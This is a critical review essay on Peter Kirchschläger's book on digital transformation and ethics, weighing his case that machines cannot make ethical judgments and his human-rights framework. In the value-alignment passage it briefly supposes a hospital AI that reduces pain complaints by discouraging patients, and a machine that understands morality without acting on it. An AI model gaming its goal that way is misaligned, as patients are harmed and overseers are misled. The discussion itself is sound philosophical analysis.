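# Peter G. Kirchschläger's "Digital Transformation and Ethics" (2021)

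## The book, its structure and its terms

*Digital Transformation and Ethics* is a 537-page book by Peter G. Kirchschläger on the ethics of robots, automation and artificial intelligence. Nomos, an academic publisher in Baden-Baden, released it in English in 2021. Kirchschläger works out how to judge these technologies, and then what laws, institutions and economic arrangements should follow. The subjects range from self-driving cars and cryptocurrencies to patents and basic income. He calls the book an "introductory overview" and hopes it will prompt further work, in ethics and across disciplines.

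According to his University of Lucerne profile, Kirchschläger has held the university's chair of theological ethics and directed its Institute of Social Ethics since 2017. He has also been a visiting professor at ETH Zurich since 2023. He has degrees in theology and philosophy, and much of his earlier work concerns how to justify human rights.

The theology stays in the background. In one of the many endorsements that open the book, Alberto Múnera, a Jesuit moral theologian in Bogotá, remarks that Kirchschläger draws out Christian moral principles through their rationality, without explicitly appealing to religion. Kirchschläger's own definition of ethics requires this, because a reason that only believers could accept would not meet it. The book is not a neutral survey. In the one-page prologue, Kirchschläger asks what a dictator would wish for in order to control as many people as possible,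 and then what a company would wish for in order to turn as many people as possible into customers. His answer is that both would want everyone to be connected everywhere and always, and would want access to that network for themselves.

### Eight chapters

| Part | Pages | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | 31–48 | 18 |
| 2. The Correlation between Ethics and Technology | 49–68 | 20 |
| 3. Can Ethical Judgment Be Delegated to Technologies? | 69–96 | 28 |
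| 4. Critical Review of Terms | 97–110 | 14 |
| 5. The Complexity of Ethics | 111–116 | 6 |
| 6. Instruments for the Ethical Assessment | 117–190 | 74 |
| 7. Opportunities and Challenges from an Ethical Perspective | 191–332 | 142 |
| 8. Outlook: How to Create a Future Ethically | 333–422 | 90 |
| Two epilogues | 423–426 | 4 |
| References | 427–537 | 111 |

Chapters 2 to 5 are 68 pages of conceptual groundwork on how ethics and technology influence each other, whether a machine can make an ethical judgment (Kirchschläger thinks not), what to call the machines, and why a list of rules cannot cover all of ethics. Chapter 6 sets out three tests (responsibility, justice and human rights) and devotes about 45 of its 74 pages to human rights.

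Chapter 7 is by far the longest. It begins with a few general patterns, such as "dual use", where the same device can serve a good or a bad purpose, and then goes field by field. Democracy gets 26 pages, 17 of them on racist hate speech online. Health care and privacy get 17 each, finance and transhumanism (the project of improving humans by technical means) 12 each, and automated mobility and global injustice about ten each. Automated weapons get seven pages, the loss of paid jobs six, and the ecological impact four. At these lengths, the chapter offers an orientation and some references for each field but hardly a full treatment, so a reader interested in only one subject will probably also need a more specialised book.

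In hindsight, chapter 8 divides its space oddly. It gives three pages to the UN agency for which Kirchschläger has since campaigned, thirteen to patents, and seven to his proposal for a society with much less paid work.

References make up a fifth of the book, and the publisher's online library lists 1,588 entries in Kirchschläger's bibliography. Much of the introduction consists of quotations from other writers, some half a page long, and it is not always easy to tell which views he endorses and which he only reports.

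A German edition, *Digitale Transformation und Ethik* (2024), runs to 574 pages and opens a new Nomos series called "Ethik | Ethics". The publisher's flyer has the same description as in 2021 and mentions neither a revision nor a translator. The headings of the eight chapters and their subsections match the English ones almost exactly. The notable changes in wording are that the subtitle now puts "Künstliche Intelligenz" in quotation marks and that the proposed agency is called IDA instead of DSA. The German edition therefore looks like a translation with updated vocabulary. The extra pages are weak evidence of new material, because German usually runs longer than English, and only a page-by-page comparison would show whether Kirchschläger also rewrote passages.

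### The limits he sets himself

Kirchschläger asks in the introduction whether a book is the right form for a subject that moves this fast. He answers that the basic questions are old (what humans want to be, and whether they should do everything they are technically able to do) and that what ethics requires should not change from day to day. He then professes "epistemic modesty", acknowledging that he cannot cover digital transformation in full, has not done justice to all the relevant scholarship, and may be wrong in some of what he writes about future uses of technology. He also quotes the ethicists Wils and Mieth on the "lack of expertise, consensus and enforceability" in ethics itself.

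A footnote lists topics that deserved attention but did not receive it: sex between humans and robots, smart cities, "smart prisons", robots in space, and artificial creativity. The omission of artificial creativity matters most now, because systems that write text and make pictures came into wide public use soon afterwards. Kirchschläger (2024) discusses these systems in a public lecture at Lucerne, *Digitalisierung und «künstliche Intelligenz»*. He grants that they produce correct sentences and appealing images and relieve people of work, but compares them to cows chewing the cud and objects that truthfulness plays no part in what they do.

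Kirchschläger is modest about his facts, forecasts and choice of topics, but not about his principles. He writes that it is impossible to give reasons why justified ethical norms should not still hold for future stages of the technology. This is plausible for a principle such as human dignity, which in his account forbids putting a price on a person, and no new machine obviously refutes it. But how a principle applies depends on what machines can do and how people use them, so applying it to future technology relies on the forecasts he is modest about.

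### "Good reasons"

Kirchschläger understands ethics as the discipline that reflects on morals and seeks rational and systematic knowledge of what ought to be. It aims at claims that hold for everyone, including later generations. Such claims need what he calls "good reasons". A reason is good if one can conceive of all humans, as really free, autonomous and fully equal people, agreeing to it on ethical grounds. This agreement is a thought experiment, and he says expressly that he does not mean a worldwide referendum.

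A company might defend selling its users' data on the ground that the sale is profitable. Its shareholders may accept that reason, but it is not a good one, because it is hard to conceive of the users accepting it if they were the company's equals and free to choose. If the company argued instead that pooled records help doctors treat a disease, it would at least be giving a reason that everyone might accept.

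From this definition he draws the claim that heads chapter 5, "Ethics Is Not Democracy". People may follow every democratic procedure and still decide on something bad, so the procedure alone cannot make the result ethically legitimate. Few would dispute this. The claim concerns what is right, which is a separate question from who should hold power, so it does not commit him to rule by ethicists. In the introduction he quotes, with evident sympathy, a complaint that the algorithms of large platforms work like laws without any parliament's approval.

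Still, somebody has to carry out the thought experiment, and Kirchschläger has a view on who. He names ethics committees as a place where people forget that ethics is no democracy, and one section of chapter 8 bears the title "Ethics Committees Back to Ethicists!". (He now chairs such a body himself: Tech Policy Press lists him as president of the Swiss Federal Ethics Committee.)

The test has two weaknesses that matter for the rest of the book. First, the word "conceivable" sets such a low standard that two incompatible rules might both meet it. One can imagine free and equal people agreeing to ban the use of medical records without consent, or agreeing to allow it for research. Second, the condition that people agree "on ethical grounds" rules out universal agreement based on shared self-interest, but it requires one to know which grounds are ethical before applying the test. *Ethische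 KI?* (Kirchschläger 2022), a later journal paper, quotes a similar formula from the legal philosopher Peter Koller, for whom moral principles must be acceptable to all the persons affected, given their full equality and capacity for self-determination. Koller's version omits the phrase about ethical grounds and is probably easier to use, since one can usually say who is affected.

### The charge against the companies

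Kirchschläger applies the same standard when he attacks the technology industry, in the sharpest passage of the introduction. He mocks self-interested talk about ethics under two names. "Ethics-poetry" is what firms produce for public relations and marketing, and his examples include texts by the heads of Google and Microsoft and newspaper advertisements by Facebook. "Ethics-fairytales" are calls for regulation that suit whoever makes them. He lists a dozen people, most of them founders or executives, who want to be "part of the solution" while they carry on as before. He compares a state that asks such companies how to regulate them to a teacher who has caught pupils cheating in an exam and asks them how to supervise the next one. He also says that a few multinationals pay for research institutes, and even whole universities, to promote ideas that profit them.

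The suspicion is reasonable, because a company has an obvious interest in rules it can live with. This justifies checking its proposal closely, but not rejecting it unread. The introduction supports the suspicion only with footnotes and an analogy, and never compares a firm's stated principles with its conduct. Kirchschläger also lists Elon Musk among the self-serving voices, yet one page earlier he cites him on the danger of AI. In the 2024 lecture he cites Musk again, this time with a disclaimer, and counts the support of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in favour of the agency Kirchschläger proposes. By his own definition, it should not matter who gives a reason, only whether everyone could agree to it.

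### "Digital transformation" and "data-based systems"

Kirchschläger uses "digital transformation" as an umbrella term for digitalization, automation, robotization and the use of AI. He thinks the present change differs in kind from earlier ones, and gives six reasons in the 2022 paper: it is meant to replace workers, whereas older machines made their work easier; it needs less and less human input; it reaches every occupation, including lawyers and judges; it and globalization strengthen each other; it affects private life as much as working life; and it is happening faster. He illustrates the first reason with the automated supermarket checkout, which does not help the cashier the way the move from plough to tractor helped the farmer. But the tractor helped the farmer who owned one and put many farm labourers out of work, so the contrast may be one of degree. His argument about the range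 of occupations is stronger.

Kirchschläger's more consequential change of vocabulary is to replace "artificial intelligence", which the subtitle and introduction still use, with "data-based systems" (DS) in Chapter 4. In the 2022 paper he doubts the usual term because AI imitates human intelligence only in some areas, such as certain cognitive tasks, and even there can become at most similar to it, never equal. He also cites the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn's objection that intelligence is a matter of how one solves a problem as well as of solving it. "Data-based systems" describes what the machines do, which is to generate, collect and process large amounts of data. The 2024 lecture adds perception, prediction and decision on the basis of data. A newspaper article, *They are data-based systems, not artificial intelligence!* (2023), emphasizes the emotional and social intelligence and the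 moral capability that he thinks the machines lack.

Kirchschläger's best example, which he gives in the lecture, is a care robot. Developers could train it to cry when a patient cries, and nobody would think it felt anything. They could also train it to slap a crying patient, and it would do so just as reliably.

The new name usefully draws attention to the data, and so to where they came from, whether people consented, and who profits, questions that occupy much of chapter 7. It also discourages people from trusting a system because it sounds clever. And it fits his wider criticism of words that attribute a mind to technology, such as "autonomous machines" and "moral technologies". He notes that a chief executive of IBM took to calling the company's Watson system "he".

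The term works less well as a description. It is too broad, since a payroll program also collects and processes data, but people don't call it intelligent. It also overstates the systems' reliance on data. In chapter 5, Kirchschläger writes that they rely "exclusively on data without a theory" and accept a solution without asking why. This resembles the argument of a 2008 essay by Chris Anderson, which he quotes at length in the introduction, that with enough data, correlation suffices and hypotheses are unnecessary. Yet on the first page of chapter 5, he says that people can program such systems with ethical rules as well as train them. A rule written by a programmer is not learned from data, so "exclusively" cannot be right for all of these systems.

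The claim that machines will never equal human intelligence is a bigger problem, because Kirchschläger presents it in both the paper and the lecture as something one may presume. In the lecture he even undercuts it by granting that DS already far surpass people in some "areas of human intelligence", including logical deduction, storage and calculation. If deduction is part of intelligence and machines are better at it, then machine intelligence is not simply a myth, and what remains of his objection concerns feeling, social understanding and morals.

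In his endorsement of the book, Michael Kirby, a former judge of the High Court of Australia, explains Kirchschläger's dislike of the term "AI" by saying that it takes for granted that machines can think intelligently and morally, which has yet to be resolved. That is fair, but the replacement, "data-based systems", as Kirchschläger explains it, takes for granted that they cannot. The order of the book's chapters is a partial defence, because he argues in chapter 3 that machines lack moral capability and introduces the new term only in chapter 4. In the 2022 paper, the new term comes before the case against moral machines.

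Kirchschläger has kept using the term "data-based systems". It appears, along with "so-called 'AI'", in *Attention! “AI” doesn't even care* (2025), a University of Lucerne notice for a podcast with him. Others have been slower to adopt it. In all the statements he quotes in the lecture to support his proposals, the UN secretary-general and the Elders, a group of former leaders, refer to artificial intelligence.

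## Why the book denies machines ethical judgment

If machines could judge ethically, people could hand over to them the questions that Kirchschläger raises in his book. In the 2022 paper, Kirchschläger admits that this is tempting, because the questions are so complicated. His reasons for refusing run through chapters 2, 3 and 5 and amount to an argument in five steps:

1. Ethical judgment requires moral capability, which means recognising ethical rules for oneself, adopting them as binding and answering for what one does.
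2. Moral capability requires vulnerability, conscience, freedom, responsibility and autonomy.
3. Machines have none of these.
4. Programming and training cannot make up for the lack, because ethics consists of more than rules.
5. Humans decide whether and how to build and use machines, and can step back far enough to assess them.

He concludes that only humans can make ethical judgments, and that they cannot pass on the responsibility for them.

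### The five conditions

Kirchschläger begins chapter 3 with vulnerability and gives it about eight pages, more than any other condition. He has said little about it since. His 2024 lecture only lists it among the things machines lack, and two later articles start with conscience instead. Two passages in the book suggest what he has in mind. In chapter 5, he quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who thinks that a moral agent must understand others and know what it means to suffer. Kirby similarly writes in his endorsement that machines can inflict death and pain but cannot experience them. Being able to suffer plausibly explains why humans care about harm, but it is less clear that one must be vulnerable to a harm to judge it, since people regularly judge harms they will never undergo.

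Kirchschläger argues for each of the other four conditions in *Artificial Intelligence and the Complexity of Ethics* (Kirchschläger 2024), an English article that covers the same material as chapters 3 to 5. He describes conscience as joining what morality objectively requires with what a person experiences in one situation, with particular people. It acts as an inner authority before and after an action. He writes that machines come nowhere near this because they lack the layers of duty and experience that personal development and society form in humans. This describes conscience more than it proves that machines lack it. A critic could reply that training on human writing is also a social influence.

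Freedom matters most in the book's argument. Without it, nobody could decide for or against the good. For Kirchschläger, it includes the freedom to choose what ethics demands against one's own wishes. He argues that machines lack this freedom because humans design and build them and guide what they learn. Even a self-learning machine goes back, metaphorically, to a first line of code that a human wrote.

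This argument is weak, because a thing's origin does not determine what it can later do. Parents and teachers guide what children learn, and nobody chooses their own genes, yet Kirchschläger does not conclude that people lack freedom. He would have to show that a machine, unlike a grown child, can never come to question what its makers gave it.

Responsibility means recognising the link between one's own freedom and everyone else's, and respecting the dignity of others. It requires freedom and rationality, and Kirchschläger argues that machines cannot have it because they are not free. This argument fails if his argument about freedom does. But he also gives an example that one can accept without any theory of free will. In *Künstliche Intelligenz und ihre ethische Dimension* (Kirchschläger 2024), a German magazine article, he remarks that it makes no sense to punish a self-driving car for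 an accident by cutting off its power or scrapping it.

Kirchschläger takes his concept of autonomy from Kant, for whom humans recognise general moral rules for themselves, set them for themselves and act on them. A self-learning system can also set itself rules, for example to become more efficient, but in his view these have no ethical quality. In the lecture he imagines a self-driving car that gives itself the rule of harming people and nature to arrive sooner. A human driver could recognise that this rule is illegitimate by asking whether everyone could agree to it, but the car could not. Kirchschläger therefore wants people to call such vehicles "self-driving" rather than "autonomous".

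### The interactionist model

Kirchschläger denies machines ethical judgment, but he does not see technology as only a means to human ends. In chapter 2, which Globethics reprinted as *The Correlation between Ethics and Technology* (Kirchschläger 2023), he considers a division of labour in which ethics supplies the ends and technology the means. He finds it too crude because technology also changes the conditions under which people pursue their ends, and can introduce new ends, such as efficiency. An engineer who claims to care only about efficiency has chosen an end and has to justify it like any other.

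His alternative is the interactionist model, in which ethics and technology shape each other throughout. New devices raise ethical questions and sometimes require new rules. Ethics in turn sets limits, helps decide which research deserves funding, and protects researchers from those who would suppress their findings. In practice, Kirchschläger wants ethicists and engineers to talk from the start of a project instead of waiting until the product is finished.

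The model is hardest to defend against the claim that technology changes the people who judge it. Kirchschläger quotes the sociologist Bruno Latour, who argues that when someone takes a gun from a drawer, both the person and the gun become different. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek calls this "mediation", meaning that technologies help shape how people perceive the world and act in it. Kirchschläger accepts that humans can never entirely free themselves from this influence. But they can put the gun down, think about guns in general, and decide democratically who may make, sell and own them.

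Kirchschläger therefore separates ethical relevance from moral agency. A speed bump protects lives, and a self-driving car may save or kill people, so both matter ethically. He considers neither a moral agent, because humans decided to build them and what they should do. This is convincing for the speed bump but harder to apply to the car. In the same chapter, he writes that self-learning systems improve without human input, and he quotes a warning that even their programmers cannot always foresee what they will do. Humans decide to release such a system, but nobody decides each thing it does. He answers that many people share the responsibility and that complexity excuses none of them. That is a reasonable demand, but it concerns who should answer for the car more than who controls it.

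Kirchschläger's model also includes the view of technology as a neutral tool, the view that technology dominates society, and every mixture of the two. It is hard to think of a relation between people and machines that would contradict it, so the model does little to support his conclusion. The conclusion rests mainly on his confidence that humans can step back far enough to judge.

### Could a machine simply learn morality?

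In chapter 5, Kirchschläger takes up an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Davis wrote in 2014 that if an AI can understand human morality, there seems to be no great technical obstacle to making it act accordingly. Kirchschläger gives four replies, the first three in a sentence or two each.

*Humans create meaning.* Kirchschläger refers here to the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined a man in a closed room answering notes in Chinese using a rulebook. The man seems to the people outside to know Chinese, but he understands none of it. On this view, a machine might likewise produce correct moral sentences without understanding them. In the 2024 article, Kirchschläger adds that only humans can find a purpose for their existence and form an idea of a good life, because only they have moral capability. The reply therefore depends on chapter 3 and will not persuade a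 reader who doubted that chapter.

*The value alignment problem.* The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Kirchschläger cites, ask how to make a machine's goals match what people really want. If a hospital told a system to reduce complaints about pain, the system might discourage patients from complaining. Kirchschläger stresses that the match has to last. The Bostrom paper he cites contains a more direct answer to Davis, though Kirchschläger does not spell it out. Almost any level of intelligence could go together with almost any final goal, so a machine might understand morality perfectly and not act on it. The alignment problem shows that the task is difficult but not that it is impossible, and Russell treats it as a problem for research to solve.

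*Turning a problem into numbers does not solve it.* Kirchschläger quotes the writer Naief Yehya, who warns that computers can express almost any human problem in statistics and equations, which creates the illusion that they can solve it. The warning is sound, since a hospital that scores patients by urgency must still decide whether urgency should outweigh the chance of recovery. In the book, Kirchschläger ties this reply to the interaction of ethics and technology. In his 2024 article, he keeps only the point about that interaction here and moves the quotation to his last reply, where it fits better.

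Kirchschläger replies at length that ethics goes beyond rules. He starts from Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm humans and require it to obey them and protect itself, and notes that such a list is far from enough in reality. A machine can learn to respect human dignity and not to lie or steal. But ethics as a whole does not translate into mathematics or programming, because the unique features of a concrete situation can outrank the rule.

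### Epikeia

Aristotle calls the virtue of correcting a law where its generality leaves gaps *epikeia*. For example, a hospital ward might have a sound rule against visitors after eight in the evening, so that patients can sleep. At nine a woman arrives from abroad to see her father, who will probably not live until morning. A nurse who sends her away follows the rule but does wrong, because the rule exists for the good of the patients and here it hurts one of them. A nurse with epikeia lets her in, but still accepts the rule and would turn away the next visitor.

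An exception for dying patients would not settle every case. The father may have said that he never wants to see this daughter again, or the man in the next bed may badly need sleep after an operation. Every exception is itself a general rule and will have gaps of its own. Kirchschläger infers that humans must also keep questioning their rules and creating new ones, and that no machine can take over this task. He warns that developers who try to hand it over may have to give machines principles the developers believe to be false, because the machines cannot handle the right ones. His example in the 2024 article is an ethics that considers only consequences, which is easier to express mathematically than an ethics of duties.

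The case of the ward shows that no finite list of rules is enough, but this does not rule out machines, which need not work from a list. Kirchschläger himself says that developers can train systems as well as program them, and a system trained on many thousands of cases may respond to details nobody wrote down. He also denies that anyone can put virtue ethics, which concerns character more than rules, into mathematical form, though some researchers are trying. Stenseke's doctoral thesis, *How to build nice robots* (Lund University, 2025), proposes a framework for artificial moral cognition based on virtue theory. This is only a proposal, but it suggests that calling the task impossible is premature.

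### Following, knowing and judging

Three different claims are at work in these pages, and evidence bears on them differently.

Kirchschläger grants that machines can follow moral rules, make decisions based on them and act accordingly. In a 2022 paper, he adds that they can support humans in ethical decisions.

Kirchschläger also argues that machines cannot know that the rules they follow are ethical, and he infers that they would follow unethical rules in just the same way. In the magazine article he says that one could teach a self-driving car not to run people over, or to run over everything in its path, and it would apply either rule equally consistently. This prediction can be tested. It does not fit present language models as users find them, because developers train the models to refuse many harmful requests. It fits the developers' position better, since the same methods could have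 produced a model that complies. No behavioural test can settle whether anything in the machine is aware of the difference between ethical and unethical rules, because a refusal would look the same whether it came from awareness or from training alone.

The last claim, that machines cannot judge the exceptional case, is the most open to refutation of the three because it can be tested. One can write new cases like the one on the ward, change a detail, and see whether a system's answer changes when it should. If it did so as reliably as thoughtful people's answers do, the claim would be false as a claim about performance. Kirchschläger could still argue that machines lack awareness, but he would have given up the argument from epikeia.

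### The case for machine ethics

Machine ethics studies whether and how to build machines that take moral considerations into account. Its best argument is practical. A robot vacuum cleaner may come across a ladybird. A care robot has to decide how often to remind a patient to take a pill, and how long to wait before calling the family of someone who has not moved. Health, privacy and independence conflict in these decisions, and no human is present to make them. The designers cannot foresee every case, just as the makers of a chess program cannot foresee each of its moves. If they don't make the robot sensitive to these values, it will still act, but without taking them into account.

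Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, in *Moral Machines* (2009), call the aim "functional morality", the capacity to assess moral challenges and respond to them. It comes in degrees and requires neither consciousness nor free will. Misselhorn places artificial systems between humans and mere artefacts. She holds that they can be moral agents in a functional sense, but not full moral agents. Noller, in a discussion of Misselhorn's book, reports that she also denies that AI could fully reproduce consciousness or free will.

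Kirchschläger cites both books, and in the 2024 article he mentions functional morality as a possibility. But his five conditions are for full moral agency, which Misselhorn does not claim machines have. Their positions are closer than his tone suggests. Misselhorn also gives three arguments against letting machines make life-and-death decisions in war. One can therefore share Kirchschläger's caution without denying that machines make moral decisions of a limited kind.

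*Against Moral Deference* (2026), a newer essay, draws a similar line between systems that apply their designers' ethical standards and systems that could choose their own and act on them in new situations. A car that calculates the least harmful crash is of the first kind, and its designers remain ultimately responsible. Kirchschläger's account of autonomy fits such a car well. Whether anyone could build a system of the second kind is an open question.

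### Do machines ask why?

Behind much of this lies the claim, which Kirchschläger extends to ethical rules, that such systems accept a solution without asking "why".

The claim is no longer true as a general statement. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A proof consists of reasons, and a system that only noticed that the hypothesis holds for many numbers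 would not have produced one.

The result is also awkward for Kirchschläger's view of freedom. In the 2024 article he quotes the philosopher Jeanne Hersch, who argued that science is unthinkable without a free mind that can tell true from false and prefer the true. Either finding a proof takes less freedom than Hersch thought, or the freedom came from the humans who chose the problem and cared about the answer. The second explanation is a fair defence, since in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. But ethics has no equivalent of the independent check available for a mathematical proof, so success in mathematics is little evidence about ability in ethics.

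Studies of moral reasoning are more relevant, and their results are mixed. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), Americans rated ethical advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from "The Ethicist", a New York Times column. So a machine can offer reasons that people find good, but the raters could not tell whether those reasons had produced the advice.

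*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) gives Kirchschläger better support. Most of the models tested leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so rewording the question could reverse their advice. Someone who judges a case on its merits should give the same advice under either wording. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies and may do better or worse, but the claim about exceptional cases needs this kind of test.

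OpenAI's rules for its models have moved towards epikeia. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company retired much of its detailed guidance on style and organised the rest around five values, arguing that more capable models need judgment where instructions don't cover a case. It is also exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter. OpenAI agrees with Kirchschläger that rules have gaps but, unlike him, concludes that machines should be trained to fill them. The document states an aim and doesn't show that the models meet it. It also keeps the models within firm boundaries and under human oversight, roughly as he would want.

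Results of this kind don't affect the claim that only humans can bear responsibility. Punishing a system for a mistake would be pointless however well it decided cases on the ward. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) offers a reason that doesn't depend on how well machines perform. He argues that an ethical dilemma is a problem for the particular person who faces it, and not just for anyone in a similar situation. The nurse has to decide what she will do, and afterwards she can explain herself to the daughter. If this is the real reason for leaving ethical decisions to humans, Kirchschläger has to defend it even where a machine would have decided better.

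## How the book tests a technology: responsibility, justice and human rights

One can read Kirchschläger's three tests in chapter 6 as a procedure for finding out who answers for a system, who gains and loses from it, and whether it violates anyone's rights. The last test works as a veto. In a later article, *Securing a Future for Humanity and the Planet in Times of "AI"* (Kirchschläger 2025), he calls it an error to offset a rights violation against a technology's benefits, however large.

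### Responsibility

Kirchschläger distinguishes eight dimensions of responsibility in the book. The table instead uses five questions common among philosophers, with answers from the 2025 article.

| Question | Kirchschläger's answer |
|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | Humans alone, because machines lack moral capability |
| For what? | Designing, developing, producing and using a system, or deciding not to |
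| Towards whom? | All humans and the planet |
| Before which authority? | At present hardly any, so he proposes a UN agency |
| By what standard? | Ethical and legal norms, above all human rights |

Kirchschläger's example is an app that sexualises pictures of children. He complains that in 2025 a company could still put such an app on the market and make money from it. It is easy to say who is responsible and for what, but he finds no authority that could stop them. The EU has since filled part of this gap with a ban on "nudification" apps, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026).

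Responsibility also covers what people fail to do. Kirchschläger wants people to use data-based systems where these serve humanity, such as by classifying tumours more precisely, so a hospital that rejects such a system should have reasons too. The five questions are less helpful for dividing responsibility. If a tumour classifier fails, the developer, the hospital and the doctor may all have to answer for it, but that does not settle how much each owes the patient.

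### Justice

Kirchschläger calls his conception of justice "omni-dynamic social justice". The term had already appeared in the title of a German book chapter, *Gleichzeitig gerecht und ungerecht?* ("Just and unjust at the same time?", 2019), which suggests the problem he has in mind. An automated checkout, for example, may be fair to shoppers, who pay less, but unfair to the cashier who loses her job. As the name implies, a judgment about justice should consider everyone affected and every way in which they are affected, and should change as circumstances do. In *Gerechtigkeit und ihre christlich-sozialethische Relevanz* (Kirchschläger 2013), he had already argued that a discussion of justice must include human rights and the equality of all humans.

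The book extends this conception to future generations. *Verletzbarkeit und Menschenrechte* (Kirchschläger 2023), a German article on vulnerability and human rights that cites the book, gives as a reason that people alive now share their vulnerability with later generations and are responsible for what they do to them. If a data centre drew down the groundwater of a dry region, everyone living there today might accept this in return for jobs, but on Kirchschläger's view their agreement would not be enough.

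However, nobody can ask future people what they would accept. They may need the water, but they may also benefit from medicines that researchers discover with the data centre's help. The extension helps people remember a group they easily forget, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give that group.

### Why human rights need a justification

Kirchschläger treats human rights as a minimal standard. They protect what people need to survive and to live as humans, without prescribing what else a good life should include. Most states have accepted them in treaties, but they still need to be justified because they also restrict people. *How can we justify human rights?*, a paper that uses the same vulnerability model, argues that anyone who takes autonomy seriously has to explain why rights may limit a person's freedom. For example, an employer who is not allowed to read the staff's private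 messages can fairly ask why, and citing a treaty is not enough, because the treaty itself needs to be justified.

The claim that rights hold universally is especially controversial. Some critics dismiss the Universal Declaration of 1948 as a text "by white men about white men", because colonial powers took part in it. Kirchschläger replies that we must separate the rights that ethics can justify from what states made of them in 1948. He adds that opposition to colonialism is part of the core of human rights, and that people all over the world use the language of rights to protest against injustice. This widespread use shows that the idea has wide appeal, not that it is valid. His main reply therefore depends on whether he can justify those rights.

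### From vulnerability to rights

The justification takes up eleven pages of the book and proceeds in three "filtering" steps, which Kirchschläger also sets out in the 2023 article. He uses "vulnerability" to mean that others can attack or injure a person who lacks the means to prevent it. Some vulnerability is basic, such as mortality, and nobody can escape it. The rest varies from person to person and comes from injustice, misfortune or one's own fault. Money and power help against the variable kind, but only up to a point. He cites Thomas Hobbes's observation that the weakest person can harm even the strongest through intrigue or by joining forces with others.

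The first filtering step is a line of thought that, in his view, any human can follow:

1. A healthy woman realises that she could fall ill tomorrow, and she wants protection.
2. She notices that it is she who suffers, decides and leads her life (the "first-person perspective") and that she can take a stance towards herself (the "self-relation").
3. Harm could reach these as well. Torture, for instance, can destroy a person's sense of directing her own life.
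4. She sees that everyone else is vulnerable in the same way and has a first-person perspective too, and that nobody can live a human life without one.
5. Since nobody knows when harm will come, she concludes that it is most reasonable and advantageous to grant rights to everyone, herself included. These rights should prevent harm or compensate for it, and they bring duties with them.
6. New kinds of harm may appear, so people may have to recognise new rights.

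Kirchschläger insists that vulnerability has no moral quality in itself. His *principle of vulnerability* adds the moral claim that everyone's first-person perspective and self-relation deserve protection. In his view, people have human rights because they reflect on their vulnerability and then grant one another protection, not merely because they are vulnerable. He holds that the principle sets humans apart from all other living beings.

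This creates a problem with newborn babies and people with severe dementia, who cannot reflect in this way. Kirchschläger clearly means to include them, since he writes that the moral community makes *all* humans holders of rights, but he needs a reason to do so. If the reason is that they can suffer harm, it is hard to see why it should not apply to animals, at least to some degree.

### Choosing what to protect

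Not every injury calls for a human right, so in the second filtering step Kirchschläger starts from the injustices people have suffered in history and derives eight criteria for selecting among them. He applies the criteria in the third step.

| Criterion | A right qualifies if ... |
|---|---|
| Fundamentality | it protects something people need to survive or to live as humans |
| Universality | there are rational grounds for protecting everyone, everywhere and always |
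| Inalienability | nobody can earn it or lose it |
| Justiciability | a legal system can enforce it |
| Multidimensionality | it makes sense in law, politics, morality and history |
| Categorical character | people need not meet any condition to have it |
| Equality | everyone can enjoy it without distinction |
| Individual validity | a person can hold it independently of any group |

Protection from torture meets all eight criteria. A right to keep a favourite app fails the first, since people can live without it. Internet access is a harder case. It was hardly fundamental in 1990, but it may be fundamental where the state accepts welfare applications only online. The criteria show what needs to be argued, but reasonable people could still disagree on the answer.

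Several of the criteria, such as inalienability and equality, are features that lawyers already ascribe to human rights, so Kirchschläger may have chosen them to fit the existing list. He does try to derive them from the first step, arguing, for example, that because harm is unpredictable, nobody should have to meet a condition before receiving protection. That is a fair argument for the categorical character, but the derivation of multidimensionality is much weaker.

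Kirchschläger uses the result against attempts to exclude people. In the article he collects ten arguments that opponents of votes for women used in Switzerland in the last third of the 20th century. They claimed, among other things, that women did not want the vote, that they lacked the competence for it, that it would bring Bolshevism into the country, and that Switzerland was a special case and had done well without it. He observes that people all over the world use the same arguments whenever they want to deny somebody rights, so the arguments can't really be about what is special to one country. This answers the appeal to tradition well, but it doesn't answer the claim about competence. An argument can be common and still be sound, so he needs the justification itself to refute that claim.

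### Prudence, conflicts and the minimum

The most serious objection is that the first filtering step leads to prudence rather than morality. The woman in the example grants rights to others because this is the best deal for her. Kirchschläger argues that keeping the deal would be wise even if nobody enforced it, because people cannot know when their vulnerability will turn into an injury, and equal rights are the best solution under that uncertainty.

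This argument is convincing for people who have no idea what will happen to them, but the owner of a large company knows that he is unlikely to go hungry or need asylum. Even someone who is completely uncertain has reason only to want a system of rights to exist, and he can want that while breaking its rules whenever nobody is looking. The appeal to advantage also fits badly with Kirchschläger's own definition of a good reason, which requires agreement on ethical grounds.

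If Kirchschläger dropped the appeal and relied only on the moral claim that everyone's first-person perspective deserves protection, he would have to say where that claim comes from. Kottow (2005), in *Vulnerability*, agrees with him that vulnerability is not normative in itself, but thinks it fundamental enough to inspire demands for protection. Neal, in *Not gods but animals*, notes that many approaches to ethics hold that vulnerability calls for an ethical response, and understands human dignity as such a response. Both positions assume that harm to others matters morally. Most people accept this, and for them Kirchschläger explains well what human rights are for, but a sceptic who doesn't accept it can follow every step of his argument and remain a careful egoist.

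Kirchschläger also discusses someone who sees no need for protection because they seek suffering for religious reasons or think it irrelevant to salvation. He replies that this person's freedom to believe is itself vulnerable. This is a neat answer, but it supports freedom of religion better than it supports a right to food, for example.

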